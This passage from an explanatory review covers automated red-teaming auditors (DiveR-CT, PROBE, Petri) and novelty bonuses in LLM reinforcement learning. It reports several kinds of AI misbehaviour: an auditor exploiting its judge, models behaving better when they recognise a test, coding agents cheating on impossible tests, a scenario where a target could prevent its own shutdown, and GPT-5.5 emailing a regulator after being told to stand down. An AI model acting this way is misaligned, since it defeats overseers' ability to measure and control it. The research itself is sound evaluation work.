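Toxicity also swung above and below its threshold during training, as constrained quantities often do under a multiplier. In a robot, swings like these would mean repeated accidents. Zhao and colleagues think the swings help an audit, because each period of low toxicity lets the auditor leave a familiar topic and reach the threshold again through a new one. This is plausible, but they did not compare DiveR-CT with a version with a steadier multiplier.

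Prompts can also pass the gibberish detector without resembling what a person would write. Several of the printed examples are roughly grammatical but make little sense. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the prompts' wording overlapped with a curated set of harmful prompts. At the middle success rate, the overlap score was 0.070 for DiveR-CT and 0.040 for CRT, compared with 0.170 for the auditor before training. A fluency threshold also doesn't measure whether a whole conversation is plausible.

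### Later tests of the same idea

In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt five methods on the same training code, with GPT-2 as both auditor and target. DiveR-CT combined toxicity with readable prompts better than CRT and plain reinforcement learning did. But in this version the auditor maximised toxicity and had a threshold only for gibberish, so the result doesn't test whether harm should be a condition rather than a goal. The nearest-neighbour reward may also explain part of DiveR-CT's advantage.

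Zheng and colleagues found that a badly chosen step size made the gibberish multiplier swing severely. Their remedy looks only at whether the auditor has broken the limit, not by how much. It updates λ to reduce

−(1 − y) log(1 − λ) − y log λ

where y is 1 if the auditor is over the limit and 0 otherwise. This pulls λ towards 1 after a violation and towards 0 when there is slack. It gave a steadier multiplier and fewer gibberish prompts. The drawback is that λ can't go above 1, so a strong enough novelty reward could outweigh the constraint for good.

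Ding and colleagues ran DiveR-CT with a harm threshold of 0.7 and CRT with a fixed weight against seven newer models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with 10,240 prompts each. DiveR-CT's success rate stayed between 66% and 82%, while CRT's ranged from 57% to 97%. DiveR-CT's steadier success rate therefore seems to extend to stronger models. Its gain in variety is less clear, since its successful prompts differed more in meaning than CRT's on only four of the seven models.

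Neither method covered many topics. Ding and colleagues measured topic variety with vectors from a safety classifier, which are close together when two prompts concern the same kind of harm, even if the wording differs. On GPT-4o, DiveR-CT scored 0.48 for variety of meaning, close to the 0.52 of their own method, but only 0.017 for variety of topic, compared with 0.139 for theirs. An auditor can apparently earn a nearest-neighbour reward by changing the setting and characters of a request while asking for the same thing.

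When Ding and colleagues added a topic reward to DiveR-CT, its topic score rose to 0.048, but its success rate fell from 79.9% to 48.1%. A threshold of 0.7 should have prevented most of that fall. The multiplier may not have had time to adjust, because the run had only 160 training steps and the settings list a 50-step delay for its updates. The success rate also came from a vote among five judges, while the constraint used one judge's score.

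Adding a diversity reward can do more damage when no threshold protects the success rate. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that such a reward helped some auditors write more varied prompts and succeed more often on unfamiliar goals, but that other runs collapsed and produced very poor auditors.

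## How can an auditor be kept realistic?

An auditor can write fluent prompts that no real user would send, so a fluency threshold doesn't make an audit realistic. Newer auditing systems score how plausible a simulated user is, filter out implausible actions, or build tests from real software and conversations. Only some use curiosity. These measures have made audits harder to tell from ordinary use, although realistic audits sometimes find fewer failures. The measures also don't stop an auditor from exploiting a faulty judge.

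### Failures that ordinary users could reach

A message to a booking assistant could pass *DiveR-CT*'s gibberish detector while claiming to come from a staff login, which no customer has. If the assistant then misbehaves, its developers learn little about how it will behave with customers.

How often a failure happens after release depends on both how often users send the prompt and how often the model fails on it. Suppose prompt A always causes a failure, but one conversation in a billion contains it. Prompt B causes a failure once in a thousand tries, and one conversation in 10,000 contains it. Over a billion conversations, A leads to about one failure and B to about 100. An auditor rewarded for its success rate would still choose A.

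Unlikely prompts matter more when people attack a model on purpose, because an attacker can search for prompt A and reuse it. B is the bigger problem for accidents in ordinary use. The AI company Anthropic similarly says that methods that optimise individual prompts tend to find queries that are unlikely to appear in that exact form in real use. Its method, abstractive red-teaming, searches for categories of natural queries instead.

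*RareTrap*, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), estimates the probability of severe behaviour when prompts come from a stated distribution, so its estimates are only as realistic as that distribution. The estimates agreed closely with ordinary random sampling where the researchers tried both, but the researchers did not validate the method on much rarer events.

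### PROBE's simulated customer

*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma et al., 2026) trained an auditor to pose as a customer of a simulated flight-booking agent. The agent has eight tools for finding, holding, booking, changing and cancelling flights, and it must follow 20 rules, such as quoting prices only in US dollars and getting explicit confirmation before changing a booking. The agent could politely book the right flight and still break the confirmation rule, so a program checks every tool call as well as the conversation.

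The auditor has 4 billion parameters and the target has 30 billion. Apart from the reward it receives during training, the auditor sees only what a customer would see, so it never sees the rules, the database or the tool calls. A customer could therefore cause any genuine failure the auditor finds, though this doesn't show how many customers would.

In one conversation, the auditor asked for flights to an airport without giving a departure city. The target's reply asked for the city and looked fine on its own, but the target also ran a search without the city, which broke a rule about tool inputs.

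The reward for each turn has four parts:

r = r_violation + a·r_progress + τ·r_novelty + c·r_plausibility

Each rule has a severity of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The auditor earns a violation reward equal to that severity the first time the target breaks the rule in a conversation, half as much the second time and nothing after that. Ten violations of a rule with severity 0.5 in one conversation therefore earn 0.75, while one violation each of two rules with severity 2 earns 4.

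The progress reward encourages the auditor to reach new stages of a conversation, such as a search or a booking. The novelty reward, which is the intrinsic one, is higher for rules the target has rarely broken during training, with an extra bonus the first time a rule is broken. It is like the count bonus in the maze, with rules in place of cells. It encourages the auditor to find different failures rather than different wordings, but it works only for rules the designers have listed.

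During training, the novelty weight τ rises from 0.1 to 0.4, while the progress weight a falls from 0.5 to 0.1. This differs from many games, where the bonus fades over time. The auditor first learns to reach useful stages of a conversation and then looks for rules it has rarely triggered.

The plausibility score falls when the auditor writes like an assistant, claims access it doesn't have, uses formatted lists, writes too much or echoes the target's last message.

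### Plausibility as a weighted term

*PROBE* adds the plausibility score to the reward with a fixed weight c of 0.35. Mishra and colleagues describe plausibility as a constraint, but *PROBE* has no plausibility threshold and no multiplier λ, so the auditor can accept lower plausibility in exchange for more violations.

The program rescales each part of the reward by its recent average and standard deviation. If we ignore progress and novelty, a message loses 0.35 for being one standard deviation less plausible than usual and gains 1 for scoring one standard deviation higher on violations. The auditor therefore benefits from a less plausible message as long as each standard deviation gained on violations lowers plausibility by less than about 2.9 standard deviations.

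The auditor's messages became more realistic as Mishra and colleagues developed the reward. With an early version that had weak plausibility terms, messages ran to more than 130 words, and the auditor confused its role with the assistant's 58% of the time. Role confusion fell to 11% with the next version, but that version also introduced new instructions, scenarios and rewards, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the plausibility score.

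Mishra and colleagues then varied only the plausibility weight. At the stage of training they compared, the auditor triggered violations of ten rules with the usual weight, the same ten with half the weight, and nine with double the weight. Raising the weight therefore seems to reduce coverage only slightly within this range. The test counted rules and violations, so it doesn't show whether a higher weight made the customer more believable.

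### Many violations, few rules

The main measure is coverage, the share of the 20 rules that the target breaks at least once in 50 test conversations. An untrained auditor with 30 billion parameters reached 35% coverage, and the best of the trained auditors reached 60%. For these scores, a language model judged four of the rules. When Mishra and colleagues re-scored the conversations with fixed programs for all 20 rules, the best of the trained auditors reached 55% and the untrained one stayed at 35%.

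They compared three training methods. GRPO generates several candidate messages at the same point in a conversation and reinforces those with above-average rewards. DPO learns from the best and worst candidates. The third method uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet), as *Stable-GFlowNet* does. These are the results after re-scoring:

| Auditor | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 5% |
| Fixed scripts by an expert who knew what would break each rule | 55% |
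| Untrained 30-billion-parameter model | 35% |
| The same model with example conversations | 45% |
| *PROBE* with GRPO or DPO | 55% |
| *PROBE* with a GFlowNet | 45% |
| GFlowNet with a reward for any violation | 35% |
| Cooperative simulated customer | 60% |

Mishra and colleagues call the GFlowNet rewarded for any violation a diversity-only auditor. It found the most violations of any auditor, but they covered only seven rules. Its training method encouraged varied conversations, but it received the same reward for a familiar failure as for a new one.

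The cooperative customer was a 30-billion-parameter model that tried to complete its trip, with no instruction to look for failures. By completing bookings, it exposed violations of one more rule than the trained auditors did, the rule about disclosing fare and cancellation terms. In conversations with trained auditors, more than 90% of the target's tool calls were searches. In the GRPO tests, the target made 461 searches but only three bookings, so it had few chances to break rules that apply at booking, such as the passenger limit.

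This suggests that an auditor should sometimes act like a customer who wants to finish the task. But a difference of one rule is too small to rank the two approaches, and the cooperative customer was played by a much larger model than the auditor.

*PROBE* reports results from one trained checkpoint per method. Across three sets of test conversations, coverage ranged from 50% to 55% with GRPO and from 55% to 60% with DPO, but results might vary more between training runs. The improvement over the untrained model is more convincing because it amounts to four rules and came from a much smaller auditor.

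The auditor also worked on a target it had not trained against, a model from Google's Gemma family, covering 40% of the rules compared with 5% for fixed scripts. In an independent customer-service benchmark, training a 9-billion-parameter auditor raised coverage only from two of ten rules to three, although the number of violations more than doubled. Every conversation in the benchmark had a fixed task, so even an untrained auditor found some failures by pursuing that task.

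### An auditor that exploited its judge

The language-model judge was badly wrong about the four rules it scored. Two of the paper's authors labelled 208 examples by hand and disagreed on only one. On the other 207, the judge agreed with them 39.6% of the time. It reported violations in 77% of the examples, while the humans reported them in 20%. A judge that never reported a violation would have agreed with the humans about 80% of the time.

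The judge had seemed reliable because it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when Mishra and colleagues repeated a question, but its consistent answers weren't necessarily accurate.

Training with GRPO made the problem worse. The judge's count of confirmation-rule violations rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a fixed program that checked whether the target had changed a booking without confirmation found no actual violations among them. The auditor had learned to produce conversations that the judge misread. The count did not increase like this with DPO.

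More realistic messages wouldn't necessarily stop the auditor from being rewarded for a judge's mistakes, because an ordinary customer request can also trigger one. A novelty bonus may not help either, because the auditor gets extra reward when a judge wrongly reports a violation of a rule that the target seldom breaks.

Re-scoring removed only the confirmation rule from the best auditors' coverage and didn't change the ranking of methods. This supports the comparison, but it doesn't undo the faulty judge's effect on the auditors' training. The fixed programs may also miss violations that depend on meaning. Checking a judge against human labels before training would be safer.

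### Investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to find prompts that lead to a chosen response. For a wanted response y, the investigator π maximises the average of

log p(y | x) − β₁ log π(x | y) + β₂ log p(x)

over its prompts x, where p gives the target model's probabilities. The first term rewards success, the second rewards variety and the third rewards fluency.

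When both weights are 1, the best investigator chooses each prompt with a probability proportional to p(x)p(y | x). Suppose one prompt has a probability of one in a thousand and leads to the response 1% of the time, while another has a probability of one in a million and always leads to it. The investigator should choose the first ten times as often. The earlier calculation for prompts A and B was similar, but here p(x) is the probability the target model assigns to a prompt, which may differ from how often users write it.

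In practice, some training runs settled on asking the target to repeat the wanted text. Such prompts are fluent but reveal little. Li and colleagues therefore trained investigators in rounds and added a bonus for prompts that earlier rounds would rarely write:

−τ log π_past(x | y)

Here π_past is the policy cover of the investigators from earlier rounds. This is an intrinsic reward like CALM's, but for whole prompts instead of tokens. At τ = 1, the reward is 2.3 for a prompt that earlier investigators would write with probability 0.1, and 13.8 for one they would write with probability 0.000001.

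The resulting prompts were more varied than those from DPO alone. Li and colleagues report success rates of 100% on a set of harmful requests with Llama-3.1 8B as the target, and 85% at eliciting false statements. These figures show that the search works, but they aren't estimates of how often users would see such failures.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of the paper's authors work, has also studied behaviours so rare that random sampling can easily miss them, just as a small batch of episodes can miss a rare accident. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it trained reinforcement learning agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a described behaviour. It also computes a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model shows the behaviour.

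### Petri's filter for unrealistic actions

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, guides its auditor with instructions instead of reinforcement learning. A person writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed. The auditor model plays the user, invents the results of the target model's tool calls and can go back to try another approach. A judge model then scores the conversation. The auditor has no intrinsic reward, so variety comes mainly from the seeds and the auditor's improvisation.

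Realism also matters in Petri because many capable models can recognise a test and may behave better during it, which would make them look safer than they are. Invented tool results give the target extra clues that it is being tested.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clue. Some come from the task itself, such as giving the target unusual authority, and removing them would change what the test measures. Others come from the environment, such as contradictory tool results, and the auditor can usually avoid them. The update added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote many of the seeds.

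The classifier works like a shield in a robot task. In *PROBE*, an implausible message can still be worth sending if it exposes enough violations, but Petri's filter applies regardless of what an action might reveal. In the current software, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the filter is off by default and requires a realism score of at least 0.6 when it is on.

On Claude models, the classifier and the new seeds together reduced signs that the target had recognised a test by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced them by 37.2% and the seeds alone by 21.7%. These figures count only cases where the target mentioned its suspicion, so they could miss cases where it noticed the test but did not mention it.

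### Real software and real conversations

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism more directly. They gave a judge model an audit and a real conversation side by side and had it pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong one, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart.

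Kissane and colleagues tested Petri on coding tasks in which the target might cheat to pass an impossible test. The realism win rate was 4.6% with invented materials and rose to 32.8% when they gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. The target cheated about as often as before.

Real materials helped much less when the scenario was unusual. In a test where the target could prevent its own shutdown, adding them left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding real materials raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real but harmful conversations for tests. An auditor trained to maximise this score might therefore learn to avoid harmful situations that occur in reality.

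*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a prompt generator whose individual messages were harder to tell from real ones. Giving it to Petri's auditor did not make whole audits more realistic, because the scenarios were still harmful and the conversations were still structured unnaturally.

Petri 3.0 includes an optional component called Dish, which runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use. According to Meridian Labs, the non-profit that took over Petri's development from Anthropic, the target then receives its real system prompt and tool descriptions, so the auditor has less to invent.

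In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) started from real conversations between programmers and coding agents. Their auditor took over partway through and continued for up to three exchanges. The realism win rate was 0.42 for these audits, 0.43 for the original conversations and 0.29 for audits that Petri built from scratch. However, much of each audit was a real conversation, so the score is a weaker measure of how realistic the auditor's own part was.

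*PROBE* and the investigator agents use intrinsic rewards, while Petri and its extensions do not:

| System | Intrinsic reward | How it encourages realism |
|---|---|---|
| *PROBE* | For rules seldom broken before | Weighted plausibility score |
| Investigator agents | For prompts unlike those from earlier rounds | Weighted fluency score |
| Petri 2.0 | None | Filter on each action and rewritten seeds |
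| Petri with Dish | None | The target's real software |
| Continuation audits | None | Real conversations as a starting point |

### Does realism make failures harder to find?

A realistic test can fail to provoke the behaviour it is meant to detect. Anthropic found that several models took fewer unrequested actions after the changes in Petri 2.0, probably because opportunities to misbehave now appeared later, among ordinary details, and some models missed or ignored them. A lower score on such a test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is safer.

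Realistic tests can still find many failures. In Lim and Neo's three scenarios, the rate of the target behaviour ranged from 1% to 94%, while realism barely changed. The scenarios involved fairly ordinary problems, such as a coding agent that changes files when the user has only asked questions.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied the trade-off by having Petri's auditor revise each action before sending it. The auditor drafts four versions, a copy of the target suggests improvements, and another copy picks the version most like real use. This raised the realism win rate from 10% to 26% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target and from 1% to 6% with GPT-5.5. The audits also strayed further from their seeds, but the gain in realism held among those that stayed on topic.

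Longer audits with more attempts used about as much computation as the revised audits. The most worrying attempt from each longer audit showed worse behaviour than the revised audits did, but was much less realistic. More attempts are therefore better for finding as many failures as possible, while revision is better if the target might behave well only because it recognises a test.

More realistic audits found more concerning behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but less in GPT-5.5. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, when it had documents showing wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no person to contact. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels. Whether the original failures matter in practice depends on how often real deployments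 combine all three conditions, which the audits did not measure.

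## How is curiosity bounded when language models are trained?

Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model's answers better but more alike, so researchers add novelty bonuses to training as well as to auditing. They limit the bonuses by capping them, fading them out, or giving them only for certain tokens or answers. The KL penalty, an older limit, keeps a model close to its starting point. It is standard in training on human preferences, but many researchers have dropped it for mathematical reasoning. The newer methods increase variety and often accuracy, but their main tests do not measure safety.

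### Why training narrows a model's answers

Suppose a maths problem has two correct solutions, A and B. Before training, a model writes A 60% of the time, B 20% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. If every correct answer earns a reward of 1, a model that always writes A earns as much as one that alternates between A and B. The model also samples A more often at first, so training reinforces A more often and A's lead can grow. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), models often lose variety in both wording and meaning this way.

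*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) measured how reinforcement learning affects pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training generally raised pass@k for small k, but for large k the trained model could do worse than the original, because extra attempts help less if they are alike. A bonus for responses with unusual internal representations removed this decline.

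The KL penalty also protects variety, up to a point. The objective is the same as for an auditor trained with a KL penalty, so the best policy again weights each answer's probability under π_ref, the original model, by exp(r/β). With β = 0.5, the possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | A | B | Wrong | Reward | Divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
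| Best under the penalty | 72.5% | 24.2% | 3.3% | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that, under the best policy, any two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, whatever the penalty's weight β. If correct answer A starts out three times as likely as correct answer B, it stays three times as likely. The penalty can therefore preserve the original balance between correct answers, but it can't make it more even.

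The incentive to keep B is also tiny when β is small. At β = 0.001, a model that always writes A scores only 0.0003 below the best policy. The penalty applies to answers that π_ref rarely gives, but not to the loss of answers that π_ref often gives. *ARMOR* (2026) describes how a model can therefore settle on a few familiar shortcuts with little penalty.

### How a novelty bonus can reward bad text

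A bonus for every token can reward verbosity. If each token adds 0.01, a 200-token answer gets a bonus of 2 and a 600-token answer gets 6. *Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler problem with random network distillation (RND). If the predictor trains on every partial response, it trains on short ones far more often, since every long response begins with a short one. Its error stays higher on long text, so longer responses get a larger novelty bonus.

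A bonus can also reward nonsense. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model was rewarded for diversity and for correct final answers to school maths problems. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random text. When the researchers multiplied the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the question, the model added random text that was superficially related to the question. The problem did not occur when a reward model judged the whole response.

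Irrelevant steps are harder to exclude. A solution that contains one can still be new, readable and correct, so it may pass all of these checks.

### CD-RLHF rewards only less likely tokens

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and the language model then trains to score well on it. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a curiosity bonus to the second stage. Their method, CD-RLHF, maximises

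R − βD_KL(π‖π_ref) + τJ_I

where R is the reward model's score and J_I is the total bonus for the tokens in the answer. The bonus is a prediction error, like the curiosity module's, for the internal representation of the text after each new token.

The model receives this bonus only when it chooses a token other than its most likely one. If it gives "the" a probability of 70% and "a" 20%, it receives no bonus for choosing "the" but receives the prediction error for choosing "a". About 20% of tokens qualify. Sun and colleagues also use a small τ because the raw bonuses were much larger than the reward model's scores.

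They tested CD-RLHF on summarisation and instruction following, using four models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. These are the summarisation results, with variety measured as the share of distinct word sequences among ten answers to the same prompt:

| Model | Variety before RLHF | After RLHF | After CD-RLHF | Change in reward-model score from RLHF to CD-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.404 | 0.213 | 0.284 | +0.05 |
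| Gemma-7B | 0.358 | 0.118 | 0.136 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.367 | 0.172 | 0.242 | +0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.354 | 0.228 | 0.292 | +0.16 |

CD-RLHF recovered some of the lost variety, but far from all of it. Variety, averaged over four measures, was 6% to 18% higher than with ordinary RLHF on summarisation and 7% to 14% higher on instruction following. The reward-model score never fell by more than 0.03. The language models were trained with this same reward model, so its score might not reflect some kinds of damage, but GPT-4 also gave all four CD-RLHF models higher overall scores on a separate set of questions.

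Restricting the curiosity bonus to less likely tokens seems to protect quality. When Sun and colleagues gave the bonus to every token, Gemma-2B's summaries were about as varied as before, but their reward-model score fell from 0.95 to 0.88. Raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased variety and lowered quality, with or without the bonus.

### CDE caps the bonus and then removes it

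When a program can check the answers, training needs no reward model. *CDE* uses this kind of training on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Its main bonus measures how surprising a response o is to the model that wrote it:

B(o) = −(1/T) Σ log π(o_t | o₁, …, o_{t−1})

T is the number of tokens. Dividing by T removes the direct reward for length. Both correct and wrong answers can earn the bonus, but it can't exceed a third of the size of the main reward:

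r = r_E + τ min(|r_E|/3, B)

At τ = 1, correct answers therefore receive a reward between 1 and 1.33, and wrong ones between −1 and −0.67. A surprising wrong answer is penalized less than a confident one, but it always scores below a correct answer. The bonus for surprise reaches its cap once the typical probability of a response's tokens falls to about 0.72, so gibberish gains nothing from being more surprising than that.

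The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on four maths benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 48.2% with GRPO alone to 50.6% with the bonus. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%.

This gain depended on decaying τ, not on the cap alone. With a constant τ, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. It was 48.7% with linear decay, 49.7% with a gentler curve, and 50.6% with an abrupt drop. The cap may still prevent worse behaviour that the experiment did not test.

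A second version of *CDE* trains several networks to estimate how well a partial answer will turn out, and bases its bonus on their disagreement. With 16 estimates, average accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 46.5% for ordinary PPO. The bonus had no scheduled decay, but it partly faded by itself because the disagreement shrank during training.

### i-MENTOR rewards novelty in wrong answers

Gao and colleagues give a novelty bonus only to wrong answers. Their method, i-MENTOR (later renamed IMAGINE), applies RND to the whole response rather than to each partial response. This removes the sampling bias towards length, though the trained model still wrote longer answers on average.

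Rewarding wrong answers is meant to help with problems that the model can't yet solve. If every response to a question is wrong and gets the same reward, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. An i-MENTOR bonus at least encourages the model to try different responses.

Gao and colleagues cap the curiosity bonus at 0.5 and multiply it by 40/(40 + n), so it shrinks as n grows. If n counts training steps, the maximum is 0.25 after 40 steps and about 0.07 after 250. They add the bonus after GRPO has compared the responses, so that it doesn't distort the comparison.

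Suppose one of five responses is correct. If we ignore a small reward for correct formatting, GRPO gives the correct response a training signal of 2 and each wrong one −0.5. The full bonus raises a wrong response to 0, so training stops discouraging it but does not reinforce it. If all five are wrong, their signals are 0 and the bonus can raise them to 0.5. The model then learns only from novelty, and only the cap and the decay limit novelty's influence.

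i-MENTOR raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B trained with GRPO from 80.8% to 82.5% on school maths and from 38.7% to 47.4% on Countdown-4, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 22% in relative terms, but only from 9 to 11 correct answers out of 30.

On an easier version of Countdown, the whole-response bonus raised accuracy from 67.1% to 69.4%. Restricting the bonus to wrong answers raised accuracy further to 70.7%, and adding the bonus after the comparison raised it to 71.3%. The last two gains are smaller than the reported spread of about two points. Bonuses much larger than the correctness reward hurt performance, so the cap probably matters more than the restriction to wrong answers.

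### Should reasoning training keep the KL penalty?

CDE and i-MENTOR both set the penalty weight β to 0 in their main experiments. Gao and colleagues compared values of β on Countdown-4 with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy was 38.7% with no penalty, 36.7% at β = 0.001 and 17.8% at β = 0.01.

*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the usual penalty confines a model to reasoning that π_ref could already produce. In theory, the penalty discourages new reasoning without ruling it out, because the reward for a correct answer can outweigh a small penalty, as novelty can in CALM. But the model has to find the solution first, and a penalty that keeps it close to π_ref can make this less likely.

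*Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping the penalty in long training runs, having found that it kept training stable, maintained variety and reduced overfitting to misleading rewards. Because the penalty could eventually dominate training, the researchers periodically replaced π_ref with a recent copy of the model. With these replacements, the penalty still limits how fast the model changes, but no longer how far it can move from the original.

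The penalty matters more when the reward comes from a reward model. Bista explains that without the penalty, a language model may exploit the reward model's errors. A program that checks a maths answer leaves fewer errors to exploit, so even if CDE can do without the penalty, CD-RLHF has a good reason to keep it.

A penalty can also push training in the wrong direction. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training in which the model's most common answer counts as correct. The penalty adds up over tokens, so changing only the final answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing the reasoning. If the penalty is 0.1 per changed token, it totals 0.5 for 5 answer tokens and 50 for 500 reasoning tokens.

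*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that few experiments have tested how the details of the penalty affect results. The best β for one method may therefore not suit another. The evidence supports dropping the penalty in some short runs with checkable answers, but not as a general rule.

### Rewarding only correct novelty

Several newer methods give the bonus only to correct answers. In *ExTra*, the bonus is 1 minus a response's highest cosine similarity to any earlier response to the same question, much like *DiveR-CT*'s nearest-neighbour reward. On six maths benchmarks, this bonus alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy by 4.0 percentage points and its pass@16 by 4.2 points compared with GRPO.

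A bonus given only for correct solutions has no effect on problems that the model never solves. For these problems, *ExTra* restarts the model from a promising part of a failed solution. With both the bonus and the restarts, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 52.0% and pass@16 from 66.4% to 73.2%.

The choice of τ still mattered with the correctness condition. Accuracy was 52.0% at τ = 1 but 41.6% at τ = 5, below the 48.0% that *ExTra* achieved with restarts and no novelty bonus. Comparing meanings worked better than counting new word sequences, especially for pass@16, which was 73.2% compared with 68.2%.

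Other methods combine the condition with further limits. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) reduces the bonus weight during training, even though its bonus is designed to leave the best policy unchanged. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) caps the bonus at 20% of the maximum task reward. The bonus measures novelty against a frozen copy of the starting model, so it rewards some departures that a KL penalty would discourage.

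A novelty bonus may not always be necessary. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that searched for information expanded their abilities more with task reward alone than with the bonus added. However, a technical fault stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps, so the comparison is weak.

### Keeping the explorer separate

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) uses one model to explore and trains a second on the explorer's best work. The explorer gets a novelty bonus, based on random network distillation (RND), only for correct answers. When all answers got the bonus, training became unstable because the explorer could increase its reward by writing "novel garbage".

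A filter then keeps correct solutions that finish within a length limit and contain no loops, and selects the shortest one for each problem. This should remove many unnecessary steps. The second model, the student, learns to imitate at most 500 of these solutions per round and then trains on correctness alone.

With three small models, one round of this method beat DAPO, a variant of GRPO, even when DAPO trained for four times as many steps. Adding the novelty bonus directly to DAPO made answers more varied but slightly reduced maths performance. It also lowered scores on general-knowledge tests, a drop that a maths reward can't measure. The student avoided these losses because it never received the bonus. The filter is therefore the main bound on what the student learns, although the explorer's novelty bonus still needs a weight.

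### A quality threshold, at least in theory

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, make variety the goal and quality the condition, much as *DiveR-CT* does for audit prompts:

maximise H(π) subject to average reward ≥ R and, optionally, D_KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers. Without the KL limit, the best policy gives equally good answers the same probability, so A and B in the earlier example would be equally likely. With the limit, the best policy is proportional to

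π_ref^(λ₂/(1 + λ₂)) exp(λ₁r/(1 + λ₂))

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the multipliers for quality and similarity. At λ₂ = 1, A would be about 1.7 times as likely as B, instead of three times.

In practice, Pan and colleagues choose the multipliers by hand and keep them fixed, so their experiments use fixed penalties, not thresholds. Both versions still produced more varied answers than RLHF with all four models tested on preference data. Fixed weights are also still used for tasks without checkable answers. For example, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds optional exploration bonuses with a weight of 0.1.

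### Accuracy without a safety test

The main results for CD-RLHF, CDE and i-MENTOR cover quality, variety and accuracy, but include no separate measure of harmful answers. CDE's results include one measure of reliability, which compares the model's confidence in correct and wrong answers. With ordinary GRPO, the model gradually became as confident in wrong answers as in correct ones, but with the bonus for surprising responses, it remained more confident in correct ones. This difference could help users judge when to trust an answer, but a well-calibrated model can still give dangerous advice.

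Punjwani and Goldblum's tests went furthest beyond the training task, covering general knowledge, logic and instruction following. They found a loss of knowledge, which shows why a correctness check is not enough, but they did not test for harm.

An average quality score can also hide rare harm. If one answer in 1,000 became harmful and its reward-model score fell by 5 points, the average would fall by only 0.005. Sun and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.03 as minimal, so their comparison could easily miss such a change.
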